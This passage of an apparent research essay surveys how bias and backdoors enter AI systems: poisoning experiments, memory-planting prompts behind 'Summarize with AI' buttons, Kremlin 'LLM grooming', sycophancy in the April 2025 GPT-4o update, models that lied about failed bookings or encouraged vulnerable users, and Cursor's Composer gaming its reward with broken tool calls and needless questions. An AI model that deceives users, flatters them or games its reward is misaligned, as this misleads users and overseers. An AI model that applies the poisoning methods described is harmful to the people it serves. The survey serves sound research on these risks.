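Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for the model to learn to attribute the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (*q* = 1) raises *L* to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03. Likewise, in the experiment, the use of German fell back to zero when general instructions replaced the clean lists.

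Adding clean data also strengthened a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its test under an instruction that invited this. Training on them alone had little effect. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. With enough clean examples added that only a fifth of the data was poisoned, the rate reached 15.7%. A company that tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore conclude that the batch was harmless, then create the backdoor by adding it to clean data.

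It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models on data they had designed themselves and did not test pre-training. They also cite studies in which clean data weakened poison. In one, by Rando and Tramèr, poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data failed to plant a backdoor that worked on every request. So the percentage of poisoned data may still matter for some attacks, and the fixed number is not a general law.

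### One large run or many small updates

An attacker who targets a large pre-training run has to put text on the web, wait months and hope that a developer collects it. Later training, much of it on clean data, may then weaken any backdoor the text creates. A company that updates its assistant every week from users' conversations is an easier target. The attacker can submit poisoned data by using the product, check whether the attack worked after the next update and try again the following week. Poison in the newest update also reaches the public before later training can weaken it.

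Some experimental evidence supports this. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. An attacker therefore benefits little from the small size of an update, and mainly from getting many attempts and possibly adding to earlier ones.

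How much the effect of repeated poisoning builds up depends on how fast it fades. Suppose an attacker gets *n* poisoned examples into each update, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives to the next update. The total effect levels off at the equivalent of *n*/(1 − *r*) examples. With five examples per update and 98% of the effect surviving, it approaches 250. With 90% surviving, it never passes 50, so an attack that needs 250 fails however long it continues.

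Small updates also help the defender, because poison is easier to find in them. In an update of 10,000 conversations, 250 poisoned ones are one in 40. In the largest collection that Souly and colleagues used, 250 documents are about one in 620,000, if the clean documents are of similar length. None of these experiments involved a long series of small updates, so the view that frequent updating is more dangerous still depends mainly on argument.

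### Recommendations planted in memory

An attack on memory or retrieval may need only one note or one web page. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying this on ordinary customers through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, which opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saved this instruction as a note, it could favour the company in later conversations about something else.

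In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Some probably created their requests with ready-made tools for adding such buttons, which were freely available. The tools' makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

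Microsoft counted these attempts to create a commercial slant, but did not count how often they changed a recommendation. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The company sells an assistant and security software, so it has an interest in how serious the problem looks and in how well its protections appear to work.

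Cleaner pre-training text would not have helped, because the fault is not in the model's weights. Assistants with memory are supposed to save what users ask them to, and the planted request arrives as if the user had typed it. Users can delete a planted note if they notice it. Each note affects only one user, but a button that thousands of people click can slant the advice they all receive.

### The dispute over the Pravda sites

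The best-documented argument about poisoned web pages concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites based in Moscow. The network published 3.6 million articles across 150 web domains in 2024, according to a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The AI Incident Database has preserved the report. NewsGuard argued in March 2025 that the articles were meant for AI systems, which would pick them up in training or through web searches. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

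NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about false stories from the network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reported that 33.5% of the answers repeated the falsehood, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 8% of answers and used them to back a false claim in only 1%. The researchers also complain that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, and that it chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters.

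They explain the remaining citations by "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Almost all the references to Pravda came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched its stories. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, it should also have appeared in answers to broader questions.

This argument counts against the idea that Pravda has changed the models' general outlook, but it is weaker against poisoning by retrieval. Someone who invents a story that no other outlet covers creates a data void and fills it at the same time, so a successful attack would produce citations only on narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create some voids deliberately. They also describe their study as preliminary, and its 13 questions were all in English.

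The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates news sites, studied only such voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Two models answered questions about contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or doubted it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

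One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Mistral once answered yes without a caveat. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. The ministry's report was from July 2026, so the text developers had filtered before training these models almost certainly didn't contain it.

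A much larger study supports the sceptics on what most people are likely to see. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated system that put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

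These results are compatible because the rate depends heavily on the questions. The Insider reported a similar pattern in a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, in which chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to manipulative ones. People who ask general questions about the war will rarely get Russian propaganda back, but the risk is much greater for those checking a story that only Kremlin-aligned sites have published. None of the audits establishes that the Pravda network shifted the chatbots' answers, because none shows what the chatbots would have said without it.

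### Language, and state media in the training text

Looking only for Pravda may also miss other sources that hostile states own or influence. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's October 2026 parliamentary election. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, found that 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) counts only sources that such states owned directly, and reports 17.8% for Russian, 6.6% for English and 1.4% for Latvian.

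The Pravda network accounted for just 1% of the hostile citations. Most were to overt Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which data voids cannot explain. They also did not increase before the election, as they might have in a coordinated campaign. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources in each one. The study shows that people who asked in Russian were sent to state-linked sources far more often than people who asked in Latvian, usually without a warning. This is a bias if the standard is equal treatment of the two groups. The answers were generally factual, so the study does not show that Russian speakers were misinformed.

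State media can also affect a model's weights. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, to material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. That was 1.64% of the Chinese text, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. They then continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B on such material. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model was asked questions in Chinese and gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons. The figure would have been about 50% if the documents had made no difference.

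Unlike the studies of gibberish, wags and number lists, this experiment measured political slant directly, and it shows that later training on a modest amount of fluent, inoffensive text can produce it. The evidence on commercial models is less direct. Nine human judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons, but the two languages differ in far more than their share of state media.

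Waight and colleagues did not find that anyone had written these articles to influence AI, so the articles don't count as poisoning. A developer could reduce their share of the training data by removing or downweighting state outlets before pre-training, but would have to repeat this for every new batch of web text.

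## Learning from the approval of sincere users

Most people who rate an assistant's answers do so sincerely. They press thumbs-up when they feel an answer helped them, and few think about how the rating will affect the model. Under Premise 3, their ratings are still a possible source of bias, because training on approval makes answers more likely to be approved, but not necessarily better.

### How approval becomes a reward

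Reinforcement learning needs a number for each output. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, gets its number from a keystroke. In a simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

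0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with a better than 25% chance. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and collecting reactions to it took about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

Nothing in this formula depends on whether the code was right. For a line of code that hardly matters, since the programmer reads it before accepting it, but for a political question the difference can be large. Suppose 55% of an assistant's users favour some policy, 45% oppose it, and all of them approve only of answers that take their side. A model that cannot tell users apart and favours the policy in a share *π* of its answers earns an average approval of

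0.55*π* + 0.45(1 − *π*) = 0.45 + 0.1*π*,

which is highest at *π* = 1. The one-weight model imitated its data and would have settled at 0.55. Training on approval instead turns a narrow majority of users into a one-sided answer for everyone. If the wording of a question gives away the user's opinion, the model can do better still by agreeing with each user in turn, which is sycophancy. Real users do not rate on agreement alone, and developers combine approval with other rewards, so the actual pull is weaker than this.

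Users reward agreement, they often cannot see whether a task succeeded, and those who give feedback are not a representative sample of the people the system serves. Approval therefore differs from quality in several ways, each of which can bias a system without anyone intending it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

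*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what happened. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, among other things. This update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

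The company has not published the weights it gave these signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in them could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a frank one, while users' ratings score it 0.3 above. If ratings have a weight of *w* and the primary signal 1 − *w*, the flattering answer's overall score exceeds the frank one's by 0.3*w* − 0.2(1 − *w*), or 0.5*w* − 0.2. Raising *w* from 0.3 to 0.5 changes this difference from −0.05 to 0.05, so the flattering answer now scores higher and training makes flattery more likely at every step.

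OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems but no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the model on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

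Those numbers were not fully independent of how the model was trained, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to training. A model that had learned to please users would do well in these trials, however it had learned to do so.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to let behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when the measurements look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates first on volunteers, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

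In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it would do little when users enjoy having their prejudices confirmed, because they may still be satisfied a year later.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a measurement of the sycophancy or the result of removing only the new reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from users' ratings. The episode is still good evidence for premise 3, because ChatGPT got worse without anyone attacking it. It is less useful as evidence for premise 2, because the restraint that weakened came from later training, not from curated pre-training text.

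### Targeting the users who are easiest to please

An experiment five months earlier had produced a more disturbing version of the same problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until satisfaction stopped rising.

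Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations about politics, the model guessed a user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was. In another setting, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users tended to rate it badly if it reported the failure. Users could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

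In a third setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. At first, all the users approved when the chatbot encouraged them. The researchers then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of users approve and describing those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice, even in a version that never told it they were gullible.

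The result is a bias against vulnerable users. It closely resembles a backdoor, except that the trigger is a type of person rather than a phrase, and no attacker is involved. Ratings from the other 98% of users cannot correct it, because the model behaves differently with them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the bias, as the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

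Williams and colleagues wrote the rules by which their simulated users rated answers, and in some settings those rules rewarded harmful answers. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, but they did not test real users. They point to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters on less sensitive tasks. No later study seems to have repeated the targeting experiment, though the closest one examines what happens when users are too polite.

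### When users give thanks for a failure

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. In each one, a small language model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The models were Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, and training changed only a small set of added weights. Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The model also took regular exams on 50 other requests, scored from 0 to 100.

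The first experiment compared different judges, with five lives for each.

| Who decided what the model learned from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves learned quickly and then got worse. In separate year-long runs, those that also read the user's reaction peaked at 52 after about six days and ended at 5. In the only year-long run that used true outcomes for learning, the model ended at 61.

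Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge, which read users' reactions and stayed fixed during each life. This worked fairly well when users reacted plainly. A later experiment used simulated users with more human manners. One asked for a pair of loafers, and when the model bought nothing, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave the attempt full marks. In three of the five lives, the model learned from reactions like this on the first night, fell to scores between 0 and 3, and never recovered. In the other two, it reached 55 and 57.

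An improved judge first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict. On recorded conversations, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although failures made up at most a tenth of what they learned from. Kongsilp does not know why. These four lives had only about two lessons a day, but shorter lives with even fewer had kept their gains.

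Interpreting users' reactions more accurately cannot help when the users have the facts wrong. On τ²-bench, a test of customer service, simulated customers talk to the model but cannot see the database where it is supposed to make the changes they request. One customer asked it to cancel all their flights and said "C'est parfait" although it had not completed the task. The judge interpreted these reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Over 30 days of learning from these reactions, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. The rate also fell, to 13%, when the model learned from true outcomes, so mistaken approval cannot explain the whole decline. The difference was clearest in airline tasks, where the success rate was 35% with learning from true outcomes and 2% with learning from customers' reactions.

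Across 97 of the WebShop lives, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (a strong rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed has little except failures to learn from. The first night provides better evidence, since all the lives began at about the same level. Of 20 lives judged by users' reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

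These models were tiny by current standards, all the users were simulated, and the study measured task success, not social bias. "Collapse" in WebShop mostly meant that a model stopped completing purchases. When a judge accepts six or fewer attempts on the first night, one bad example can have an unusually large effect on the model, whereas a commercial update can draw on millions of ratings. Many ratings average out random mistakes, but they do not help if users regularly thank the assistant for failures they cannot see. If one group of users is more inclined to thank an assistant whatever it does, the assistant may be trained on more of its failures with that group. It could then become less accurate for them, though nobody has tested this.

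### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programming is a more favourable case, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns while people use it. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests on the updated model and releases it if it has not become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

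In a test with live users, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the measures are close to the ones the company trains on.

Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model incorrectly called a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as bad outcomes. Later, because part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, Composer began asking unnecessary questions instead of attempting risky edits. Without a fix, the number of edits would have fallen steeply, so Cursor changed the reward.

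Jackson and colleagues accept that a model learning from live use has more opportunities to cheat, but argue that cheating is also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and will complain, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

The argument is reasonable for faults that annoy people, although Cursor says it found the needless questions through its own monitoring. It fails for faults that people like, since a confident programmer will give a good rating to an assistant that praises their weak design. It also fails when the person harmed is not the user. In Rickman's study of care records, care managers would rate the summaries, and an older woman whose needs are played down in one would have no say. Jackson and colleagues make their own claim conditional on the reward truly capturing what users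 want, but a reward that does so can still produce a biased system if users want bias.

SpaceX has since bought Cursor, completing the purchase on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). By early December it had renamed the product Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026). It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, describes training on curated text written by models and on prepared tasks, and Cursor's *Grok 4.7* describes longer training on harder problems, but neither mentions live feedback.

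Users' behaviour still shapes the models in slower ways. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* reports that the training data for that model, a joint project with SpaceX's AI business, included trillions of tokens recording how developers worked with AI agents. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) summarises a talk in which Cursor's Lee Robinson explained that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written comments and users' preferences between versions help determine what the company tests and trains for next. A bias that pleases users could therefore get into a later model even if nobody trains directly on their ratings.

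### Whose approval the system learns from

Cursor promises not to train on data from anyone who turns on Privacy Mode, but reserves the right to train on the prompts, code and editing actions of everyone else, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. The same rule appears in a copy of the terms dated 3 September 2026, kept by the tracking service ConductAtlas, so the rule remained in place after the purchase. More than half of all users had Privacy Mode on, according to the company's security page as quoted in a forum post, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. GitHub, which makes a similar tool called Copilot, has trained on the interactions of individual subscribers and free users since 24 April 2026 unless they opt out, but not on those of Business and Enterprise customers, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

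These privacy rules are sensible, but they mean that the users a model learns from differ from its users as a whole. Programmers at a bank with strict data rules may work quite differently from students on free accounts, and the model would learn only the students' habits.

Dissatisfied users also stop providing feedback when they leave. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live learning can only improve a model that is already good, because people do not want to use a bad model and so give it no feedback. The same applies to a model that is good for most people and bad for some. Suppose 900 users accept 40% of an assistant's suggestions, while another 100, whom it serves badly, accept 20%. The average is 38%. If those 100 leave, the average rises to 40%, and the evidence that the assistant was failing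 them disappears from its training data.

Kongsilp's customer service experiment suggests that an uneven sample can do harm even when every lesson in it is correct. In the lives that learned only from true successes, about three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, because the models succeeded at those more often than at retail tasks. The larger model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks and fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks. Its success rate on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. There were only three such lives, and the retail change is small enough to be due to chance. But an assistant that already works best for native speakers will also have most of its successes with them, and learning from those successes could widen the gap between them and other users.

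## How a system's own outputs shape the data it learns from next

Kongsilp's customer service models learned mostly from airline tasks because they already succeeded at those more often. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. According to premise 4, such a loop can turn a small skew into a large one.

A feedback loop can form when a system's decisions determine what anyone observes, when people change in response to the system, or when its outputs become training text for its successor. Researchers have analyzed simplified models of all three. A small starting bias grows in some of these models, persists in others and fades in the rest.

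### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. The patrols record the crimes they find, and the software uses those records for its next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this to one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

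Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, but the records start at 60 for A and 40 for B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The next record comes from A with probability 0.6, which makes A's share 61/101, or from B with probability 0.4, which makes it 60/101. The expected share is therefore

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6.

The same calculation applies at every later step, so the expected share stays at 60% however long patrols continue. In any one city, the share drifts by chance before it settles, usually between 50% and 70%, but nothing pulls it towards the correct 50%. The officer finds more crime in A only because the officer is there more often, and the records do not show this. The starting data has a permanent effect in this loop. If the records had begun at 50 to 50, the expected share would have stayed at 50%.

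Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result worse. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair allocation would send 52% of patrols to B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100%, whatever the initial records. The two sets of records grow like savings accounts with different interest rates, where the account with the higher rate eventually holds almost all the money.

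This can take a very long time, though. If chance is ignored, B's records grow as the 1.1th power of A's, so from a start of 60 to 40, B would not catch up until the urn held nearly 7,000 records. A system that discards old records moves faster. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two Oakland districts, in which each record had a 1% chance of being deleted after every round, the patrols converged on the busier district within 1,000 days, although its crime rate justified only 56.7% of them.

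Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discounting records from places that police watch more closely. If 60% of patrols go to A and 40% to B, the system discards 60% of the crime records from A and 40% of those from B. When crime rates are equal, A and B then supply equal numbers of new records (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6), so the uneven patrols no longer affect the balance. The correction changes only the data, not the prediction software. When the researchers applied it to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial product, the predictions stayed noisy but centred on roughly the right ratio.

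Crimes that residents report also restrain the loop, because the reports come in regardless of where the officer is. With rates of 10% and 11%, and equal weight on reported crimes and those the officer finds, the paper's formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6%, about one percentage point more than it should have. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that residents do not, and warn that the correction might fail in that case.

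If the developer of an assistant knew how likely each kind of conversation was to reach its training data, it could use the same correction by counting conversations from rarely sampled groups several times. But this can't supply conversations from people who have stopped using the assistant.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In the urn model, patrols affect how much crime the police see but not how much there is. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome itself. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, the data appears to confirm the original prediction.

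One of their examples, a biased coin, is easy to restate in terms of loans. Suppose that, without any influence from the bank, one group would default at a rate *μ* above 50% and another at a rate *μ* below it. The bank's model predicts 50% plus or minus *θ*. Its predictions push the true rates to 50% plus or minus (*μ* + *εθ*), where *ε* is the strength of the effect. Retraining then sets *θ* to what the data shows:

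*θ*<sub>t+1</sub> = *μ* + *εθ*<sub>t</sub>.

Let *μ* be 10 percentage points and *ε* be 0.3. A model that starts by treating the groups alike (*θ* = 0) moves to 10, 13 and 13.9, and settles at *μ*/(1 − *ε*), which is 14.3. A model that starts with a prejudice of 40 points moves to 22 and 16.6, and also settles at 14.3. The starting bias fades completely, so cleaner initial data has no lasting effect. But both models end with a difference between the groups that is over 40% larger than it would be without the bank's influence. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal this, because by then the predictions are correct.

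Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model's weights. The loss must curve upward everywhere by at least *γ*, and *β* limits how abruptly its slope can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between two models with different starting points by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the models converge if this factor is less than 1. Otherwise retraining may never settle. In one example, people do the opposite of what the model predicts, so retraining flips the model between 0 and 1 forever.

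The theorem gives little reassurance about chatbots. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the guarantee disappears if any one assumption fails. The theorem assumes that the loss curves upward everywhere, which is not true of large neural networks.

A newer result holds under much stronger feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes depend at least slightly on something the model cannot influence. On a video site, this "stable signal" might be a video's quality, while the site's recommendations account for most of its watch time. Hardt proves that if training penalises large predictions heavily enough, retraining eventually ranks the videos by the stable signal, even when the model's influence is far stronger, although the sizes of the predictions can remain wrong.

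This is encouraging for accuracy but less so for fairness, because a prejudice can also be a stable signal. If viewers avoid presenters with foreign accents whatever the site recommends, the retrained model will learn that preference and rank those presenters lower.

### How people pick up a bias from an AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

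New participants first judged faces alone, then worked alongside this network. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's and could change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time at baseline, 56.3% over the whole session and 61.4% in its last part. Judgements did not change significantly in another group that saw answers from people instead. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person.

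A second experiment measured a social bias. The image generator Stable Diffusion drew White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a White man in 32.4% of trials before seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures and in 38.2% afterwards. Participants who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

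The effect can also be beneficial. In a task involving moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate. Removing a bias from a system before release could therefore improve its users' judgments as well as its outputs, and make the data those users later produce a little cleaner.

Glickman and Sharot did not train a new AI on responses from the people the first one had biased, so they tested only one pass through the feedback loop and don't know whether the bias keeps growing. They also don't know how long the effect lasts. The first step, in which the network amplified the bias from 53% to 65%, is easier to explain. When they trained the network on correct labels with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3% tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it called every group of faces sad, because the best guess is always the more common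 label when nothing in a picture helps to predict it.

### When a model's outputs train its successor

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) presents a theory of how models amplify bias when they learn from earlier models' outputs. In one example, two thirds of the women photographed at a hospital are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always chooses the likelier label labels every woman a nurse. If users post those labels online and the next model trains on them, the share of women labeled as nurses rises. If the model instead assigns "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, the share stays the same.

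They also derive a limit on how far the bias can grow. Each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the latest model to the existing data. Let *δ* be the most by which a model exaggerates the bias in its training data. A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. If the excess bias in the data settles at *e*, the model's excess is at most *e* + *δ*, and only the model's share of the new data carries it, so

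*e* = (*e* + *δ*) × *k*/(*m* + *k*), which gives *e* = *δk*/*m*.

The model's excess bias is therefore at most *δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*. If models label half of the new data, the limit is twice *δ*, and if they label 80%, it is five times *δ*. Without any new human labels, the excess has no limit. The excess is measured against what people would have written, so even a model with zero excess keeps whatever bias those people have.

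In one of their experiments, a model labelled pictures of activities such as cooking. People had labelled 70% of the subjects in these pictures female, but the first model labelled 90% female. Because this gap, *δ*, was already 20 points, the limit was too high to be useful. After 16 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels, the share labelled female reached 97%. In pictures of activities that people associated with men, the share labelled male rose.

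The result was different for language models when Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences for 13 rounds. When it chose words roughly in proportion to their probability, 14.5% of its outputs were toxic at both the beginning and the end. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the share fell to 11.5%, because the model had started out less toxic than its data and the loop exaggerated that difference. The experiment measured toxicity, not social bias, but it shows that a loop can reduce a fault as well as increase it.

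### Model collapse and the value of the original data

Training on generated text can also erase rare cases. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term "model collapse" for the degradation that occurs when each model learns from the output of the previous one. Unlikely events disappear first, and eventually the outputs have little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

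Chance alone can cause model collapse. Suppose one nurse biography in a thousand mentions a rare dialect, and a model writes a thousand biographies to train its successor. Even if the model has learned the proportion perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the dialect. If none does, a successor that learns only from these biographies will never mention it, and neither will any later model in the chain. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often concern marginalised groups, so collapse could lead to bias, although they did not measure that effect.

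Their experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model, and fine-tuned each generation on text produced by the previous one. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly. The models generated text by searching for probable continuations, a method that was less stable than ordinary sampling in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, so performance may have declined more than it would have with ordinary sampling.

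*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) objects that developers seldom throw away their old data. It argues that collapse does not happen if generated text accumulates alongside the original text instead of replacing it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) explains that this remedy works when each model trains on all the data so far, without distinguishing real data from generated data.

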